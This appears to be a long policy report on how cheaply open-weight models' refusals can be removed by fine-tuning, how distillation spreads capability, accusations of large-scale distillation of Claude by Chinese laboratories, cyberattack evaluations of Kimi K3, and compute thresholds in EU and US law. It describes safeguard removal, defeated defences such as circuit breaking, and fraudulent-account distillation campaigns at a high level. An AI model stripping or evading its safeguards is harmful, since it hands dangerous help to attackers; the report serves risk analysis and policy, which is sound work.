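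O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the cost of data will deter attackers. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker would need good material on the real subject and enough expertise to recognise it, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back much, and that thousands of steps of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

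The cost of training an unfiltered model from scratch also limits how much protection data filtering can provide. Pretraining one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 15,800 hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed. At late-2026 H100 prices, that costs between $38,000 and $109,000. Often people can avoid paying even that, because an unfiltered model of similar ability may be free to download. Filtering can keep knowledge from users only where no such alternative exists, so it matters most for the best open-weight models, and only until a rival releases an unfiltered one.

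Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered biology questions well. A post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but fine-tuning removed that protection. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. This weakness may matter less when a person has already found the right passage, because they could read it themselves, but a model that can read and connect hundreds of papers might still help someone who couldn't do that alone.

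The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect the false texts still taught the models enough about biology to guess better on the tests.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge that depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any part of that data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. Whether it can work for computer security is an open question, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so much with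 what is needed to defend it.

Small developers who start from someone else's weights cannot filter the pretraining data or change pretraining in any other way. Filtering also has no effect on models that are already public.

### What an attacker gains

A model that has stopped refusing is dangerous only if it can also give useful information that the person asking is able to act on. Hossain and colleagues required their altered models to keep most of their general ability because some attacks produced models that complied with any request but had become much less capable.

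Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure how much danger the refusals were holding back. They multiplied a model's score on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, and called the result its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after someone removes the safeguards. For the Llama 3 models and biology, the results after fine-tuning were:

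| Number of weights | WMDP biology score | Complied before | Complied after | Score × compliance before | Score × compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

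Each increase in model size raises the capability available after safety training is removed. The gap between capability before and after removal dips at 70 billion weights, but only because that model already complied with 18 percent of dangerous requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also harms larger models' performance less, cutting the score for answering harmless trivia from 80 to 58 percent in the smallest model but only from 97 to 92 percent in the largest.

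The table probably understates the gap in knowledge between the large and small models. Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part. The smallest model's 57 percent is not far above that. With a correction for random guessing, the figure after removal grows about 2.6-fold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with about twofold in the table.

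In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion weights, complied with 74 percent of dangerous biology requests before tampering and 51 percent afterwards. It had few refusals to remove and little dangerous knowledge to reveal. Compliance rose from 21 to 92 percent in the version with 72 billion weights. Removing safety training therefore matters much more for a large model than for a small one, even at the same price.

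None of these numbers measures actual harm. The researchers checked whether the models answered dangerous questions, but not whether those answers were correct. Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model is as reliable on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

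A task with several stages shows more clearly what a model can do, and removing refusals won't add abilities it lacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Image models that comply with harmful requests can lead to real harm much more directly, because the output itself may be the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Making it doesn't require a laboratory or a near-frontier model.

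For text models, the best way to judge the risk of an open-weight release is to test what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Tests of the released version can be badly misleading. With safeguards in place, the largest Llama model in the table looks almost as harmless as the smallest. *MAIAM* adds that people go on altering, merging and sharing copies, so an evaluation of the original becomes less informative about each new generation. It proposes giving a model the widest access only if its safeguards have survived deliberate attempts to train them away. Few developers report such tests. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported results from harmful fine-tuning before release.

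## How cheap post-training spreads capability

Removing a model's refusals changes which requests it will carry out, but other kinds of post-training, some of them also cheap, change what it can do. A low test score often doesn't show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but isn't using it. For example, a model that answers a long sum in one step will often do better after training to write out the steps, even though that training taught it almost no arithmetic.

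Developers can cheaply add ability to a model in two main ways. They can fine-tune it on a small set of worked solutions, or use distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". The methods overlap when a stronger model writes the worked solutions, which is now common.

### Measuring the gain in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for these gains. Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores higher after some improvement, and that reaching the same score by pretraining alone would take a larger amount, C′. Then

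compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers have estimated the gains from post-training using results published by others. In one of the papers they used, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions picked the best. This method beat a 175-billion-weight model with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the method helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the checker took about 150 million tokens, or 0.05 percent of the 300 billion used in pretraining.

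| Improvement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
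| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

A gain of 20 on one test means that a model does as well on that test as one trained with 20 times the compute, but it doesn't make the model as good overall. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language tests. A method that let models look up similar text produced a gain of 43 on one text-prediction test and almost nothing on two others. Gains from asking a model to reason step by step were smaller in newer models.

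These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since built many of the methods into the models they release, so an outsider can't gain as much by adding them again.

### How distillation works

The developer collects prompts that exercise the skill the student should learn, such as programming tasks. The teacher answers them, preferably showing its reasoning. The developer discards bad answers by running the code, checking the final number or asking another model to judge. The student then trains on the remaining answers by predicting them one token at a time. For each answer,

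loss = −[ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … ]

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the prompt and all earlier tokens. A token that the student considered 10 percent likely adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 50 percent, it adds only 0.69.

In the original distillation technique, from 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next token, which are much more informative than the single token the teacher chose. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the Olmo 3 developers, explains that closed models don't give customers these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

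A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also have the student write the answers and the teacher score them, so the student learns from its own mistakes. Alibaba tried this in 2025 on its 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which had already trained on a teacher's written answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 55 to 74 percent. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 68 percent and took about ten times as much compute. Training with the teacher's scores took 1,800 GPU-hours, which would cost $3,600 at $2 an hour.

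### The low-cost reasoning models of 2025

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere showed how little training a strong model might need. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The resulting model, s1, solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8 before training, and 17 when it was made to reason for longer.

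The $14 cost excludes generating Gemini's answers, choosing 1,000 good questions from 59,000, and Alibaba's pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The pretraining alone took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly $5 million of H100 time at the same rate. Training on all 59,000 questions helped the model solve only one more problem. If the examples had been teaching it new mathematics, 59 times as many should have helped more, so they probably taught it mainly to use mathematics it had already learned.

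The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller "student" models of several sizes. Results depended heavily on the student. On the AIME math exam, the one with 1.5 billion weights scored 29 percent and the one with 32 billion scored 73 percent. Large-scale reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-weight base model, without a teacher, reached only 47 percent. Distillation was cheaper and better at that size, but it required R1 to be built first.

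### What students learned in 2026

Later experiments tested which parts of a teacher's answers matter. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student learned to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher's recorded attempts. It completed 41.5 percent of the tasks on the WebArena test when the recordings included the teacher's full reasoning, and 33.6 percent when they included only its actions. Cutting each piece of reasoning short was worse than leaving it out, with scores of 31.0 and 26.8 percent, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. Letting the teacher think for longer lowered the student's score to 24.4 percent, possibly because the teacher wrote down less of its thinking.

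*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested three commercial models as teachers for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The student's scores depended on the difficulty of the test:

| Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
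| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on easy problems probably overstates how much arithmetic the student learned, since a base model may score near zero just because it doesn't answer in the expected form. On the harder test, training on the teachers' reasoning added only one to five percentage points over training on final answers alone. Students trained on summaries of the reasoning also improved, but less than those trained on all of it.

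A good teacher model for one task may be a poor one for another. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained student models with under a billion weights to summarise and label text. A teacher that reasoned before answering raised the student's summary score by 18.7 points, while one of the same size that did not reason raised it by 0.6, which could easily be chance. A third teacher, which was larger and used with extra artificial examples, produced a student that was worse at summaries than the best summariser but better at labels.

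The student's size also affects how much distillation helps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave students part of a correct solution and measured how often they could finish it. A student with 0.6 billion weights succeeded 71 percent of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92 percent. Distillation added less to the larger student because it could already do most of what the teacher demonstrated. The smallest had more to gain, but it could not finish some solutions however much of the reasoning it saw.

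### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

These experiments used one or a few small student models. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese laboratories of distilling frontier models on a far larger scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in February, in a memo to a House committee that Mahmood cites in written testimony.

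Interconnects estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The comparable part of Olmo 3's training data was 20 billion tokens. Text from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol costs $10 per million tokens, so 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company that trains large models can easily afford that, but a hobbyist can't.

The article still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. It called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and pointed out that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse. It also argued that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and that a teacher can't supply the practice answers that make this stage expensive. A teacher can still help in other ways. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and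 that distillers also use Claude to write practice tasks.

The numbers grew much larger after that article. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
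| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

By July, DeepSeek was having more than five times as many exchanges with Claude each day as Anthropic had counted in DeepSeek's entire earlier campaign. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

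The US government took up the accusation in April, in a White House memo describing industrial-scale campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. MeriTalk reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

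China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times). Anthropic also accused SenseTime in its September report. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, discussed the February accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

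Distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is generally legitimate. Anthropic objects to the use of fake accounts and the violation of its terms of service. It knows its own traffic best, but it also competes with these companies and supports export controls on China, and outsiders can't check its attributions. The counts also don't show how much the student models improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy therefore goes further than the published evidence.

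Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training a student model. In October it said that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data, EconoTimes reports. The 2026 experiments suggest that hiding the reasoning would help, though student models can still learn something from summaries and final answers. Under an earlier safeguard, Anthropic silently made Claude Fable 5's answers worse when it suspected distillation, and it apologised after researchers complained that this could corrupt their tests, according to the news digest goargulaainews.web.app (2026).

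### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks before the weights came out, and published their results on 23 July.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

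| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at these tasks in June. K3 beat it on both tests but remained far behind the closed models. K3's one complete attack shows that it could break into a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it a way in. A real company should be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

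K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable model that blocks the request. UK AISI and CAISI warn that the results are preliminary and that K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone.

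TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence, which lets people use, change and share them. Companies that sell access to models on a large scale need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Running K3 privately is expensive compared with the models discussed so far. At 16 bits per weight, it needs 5.6 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 70 H100s. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight would reduce this to 18 H100s, far more than most individuals own but easy for a company to rent.

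### Did distillation leave a gap in K3's skills?

Just before the assessment came out, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

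Xia's dates are doubtful because Anthropic's apology for Fable's hidden safeguard came on 11 June, five weeks before K3. But Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios's specific claim either. According to the report, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the report mentions attempts on Fable only in Zhipu's case. On this evidence, Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but those answers may not have come from Fable.

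The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with advanced attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of these for a student model to learn from. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards also limit what models distilled from it can do.

Zhipu's experience supports the idea. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's attack skills after the safeguards made its results worse, and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Two other findings count against the idea. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation from a frontier model helped student models gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carried over. And CAISI (2026) rated Zhipu's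 GLM-5.2 as similar to a December 2025 American model overall but to a February 2026 one in cyber skills, so the cyber skills of a laboratory accused of the same kind of distillation did not lag behind its model's general ability.

A simpler explanation for K3's weakness might be that Moonshot has put less effort into cyber tasks. According to NIST, Moonshot's November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly at cyber tasks. Nobody outside the company can tell without K3's training data, so The Decoder's explanation remains a hypothesis.

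### What still needs expensive pretraining

For a few dollars, someone with a strong open-weight model can train it to reason at length or handle a narrow task much better. For a few million, a company with a large base model of its own can also copy newer skills, such as working through long programming jobs, sooner than it could develop them. None of the experiments brought a small model close to the frontier. DeepSeek's student models differed widely after being trained on the same examples, and the Llama student barely benefited from its teachers' reasoning on hard problems.

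The companies accused of the most distillation still spend heavily on training, and distillation has not solved their reported problems with chips and funding. Moonshot had to pretrain K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, before it could fine-tune it, and Kratsios alleges that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because an attempt to train it on Huawei chips failed, and a Chinese blogger attributed the model's lack of image and audio features to shortages of computing power and cash.

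Expensive pretraining therefore still limits who can produce a strong base model, but not who can improve one after its release. Each better open-weight model raises the level that cheap post-training can reach. Since the summer of 2026, anyone who can rent a few dozen GPUs has been able to start from K3.

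## Laws that use training compute or cost as a threshold

Compute thresholds apply to the companies that pretrain large models. They may also apply to fine-tuned and distilled models, depending on how each law counts training compute.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The act gives no exact test for this, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

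The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, but promising good safeguards doesn't count as an argument. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

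The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for ability, and its examples show why. A language model with 600 million weights passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A larger model, with 3.8 billion weights, used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement above a certain scale of use, so Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify.

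Any further training by the original provider counts towards the model's total training compute. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third threshold is very high. Turning the Olmo 3 base model into a reasoning model took about 9 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining it, so an outsider who had done the same work would have added a major ability while staying well below the threshold. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold, and said it was looking ahead to a time when modifiers use more compute.

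If the modifier can't determine or estimate how much compute the original took, a fixed number replaces the fraction. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For a model just below the systemic-risk line, a modifier who knows the original's compute can therefore use more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP before taking on any duties, while one who can't determine or estimate it can use only about 3 × 10^22.

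The compute test is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle decide that an hour of training that removed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. That looks unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

The original provider's duties may still cover small, cheap modifications. The Commission says it regulates large modifications because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of small ones and should include them in its risk assessment. For an open-weight model, that would mean testing it with its refusals removed.

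### Counting a distilled model in Europe

A company that distils a model has to count the compute used to generate the teacher model's answers, including any it discarded, unless the answers are publicly available. It does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

That adds very little. Suppose a company trains on 400 billion tokens of Claude's text, the top of Interconnects' estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Suppose also that the teacher uses 500 billion weights for each token, which is only an assumption. Writing text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the company would have to count

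2 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

or 4 percent of the EU's systemic-risk line. The teacher's own training may have taken a hundred times as much, but none of it counts. A customer also can't know how many weights a closed model uses, so it would struggle to meet the Commission's requirement that estimates be accurate to within 30 percent.

The rule has a practical advantage, because it would be hard to trace every model whose answers are in a student model's training data. But it means a distilled model's official total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

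### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law also applies to companies outside California if Californians can use their models.

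According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law requires a developer that exceeds only the compute threshold to publish a high-level transparency report. A developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for how well a developer must manage these risks.

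Under the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer by doing so, even though the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total. The definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model hasn't.

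Changing California's threshold requires a new statute. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power after opposition (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025) and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first set is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In November 2026, the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

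New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered any model distilled from such a model if the computing for the new one cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law and to use a $500 million revenue test for developers.

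The $5 million test was a sensible way to separate companies from hobbyists. It would have exempted a student model like s1, whose training run cost about $14, but could have covered a large new model that a company trained on Claude's answers. Regulators would also have had to prove that distillation took place, which can be difficult, as the dispute over Kimi K3 shows.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Because the regulator could assess a model's capabilities before approving it, the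 Act would have less need for a precise compute threshold than a law that relies on companies to report themselves.

Compute is still central to the federal debate because another draft, written by Anthropic, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote in October that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

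### SB 1047 and a price for fine-tuning

In 2024, California came close to regulating fine-tuning based on its cost. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Below that level, the fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An earlier draft also covered later changes by others. It required the developer to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications" when deciding whether a model might have a hazardous capability, according to the California Legislature's summary.

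This approach suited the way people remove safeguards better than a duty on modifiers would have. The state could easily have found the company that released the weights, but it could never have traced everyone who spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning. Supporters of open-weight models objected, correctly, that no developer can control what strangers do with a downloaded file. But a developer can test how a model behaves after cheap fine-tuning before deciding whether to release it.

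Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers.

The amount of compute allowed under a cost threshold also depends on the price of computing. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. At $6.88, the top of the late-2026 range, it buys about 2 × 10^24. A threshold set only in dollars would therefore become stricter during a chip shortage and looser when chips got cheaper. The dollar figure made little difference in SB 1047, because 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost far more than $10 million.

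### A worked example

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, which is enough for several thousand examples. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP

On an H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, that takes about three hours and costs between $7 and $20. A small team might take several times as long.

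The table compares this job with the smallest job that would make the modifier subject to each law. For the first row, suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, using a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Operations needed | Multiple of the example | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 500,000 | $3.5–10 million |
| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7,900 | $55,000–159,000 |
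| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 790,000 | $5.5–16 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 7 million | $50–143 million |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 24 million | $166–478 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, distilled models only | 1–3 × 10^24 | 250,000–720,000 | $5 million |

Even the lowest threshold is thousands of times higher than the example. No realistic adjustment would make these thresholds cover ordinary fine-tuning, and a threshold low enough to do so would also cover students, small firms and hobbyists doing harmless work. The EU and California deliberately exclude them. Their thresholds regulate the developers of large models, while someone who removes the refusals from one of those models is subject to ordinary criminal law instead.

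### How quickly a fixed line loses its hold

A threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

Suppose that an ability needs C operations today and that better methods divide this by g every year. After t years it needs C / g^t. It drops to the threshold T when

C / g^t = T, so g^t = C / T, and therefore t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

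The answer depends heavily on g:

| Compute needed today | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the threshold | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the threshold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

Making the threshold ten times lower extends how long it remains effective by only 2.1 years at the slowest rate and under seven months at the fastest. Key-length limits lost strength more slowly, at one bit every 16 months, which means attackers' computing power grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

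*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that published estimates of g range from 3 to 60. The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things.

The figure of about 3 comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard samples of text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Predicting text mainly tests pretraining, so this method misses most of what post-training adds.

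Ho and colleagues' later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combined results from many tests into a single scale and arrived at about 6. These tests ask models to answer questions and solve problems, so the scores also reflect better post-training.

Scher's 2025 estimate of up to 60 measures how much less compute later models needed to match an ability that an earlier model had already shown. Developers who are catching up can use better data and published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, so they improve much faster than anyone could without a leader to copy.

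Another difficulty affects all three. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A rate measured at one scale may therefore be badly wrong at another.

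The right value of g depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to detect when a company first reaches a dangerous ability, the slower rates are more relevant, because that company has no stronger model to learn from. If the aim is to keep the ability from everyone else, the catch-up rate matters more, and regulators have a year or less in most cases in the table. California reviews its definitions once a year and then needs a new statute to change them, so at the highest rate an ability could fall below the threshold before the statute passes.

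The formula also assumes steady progress and a known value of C, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability requires until a model has that ability.

### What Anthropic revealed about its own models

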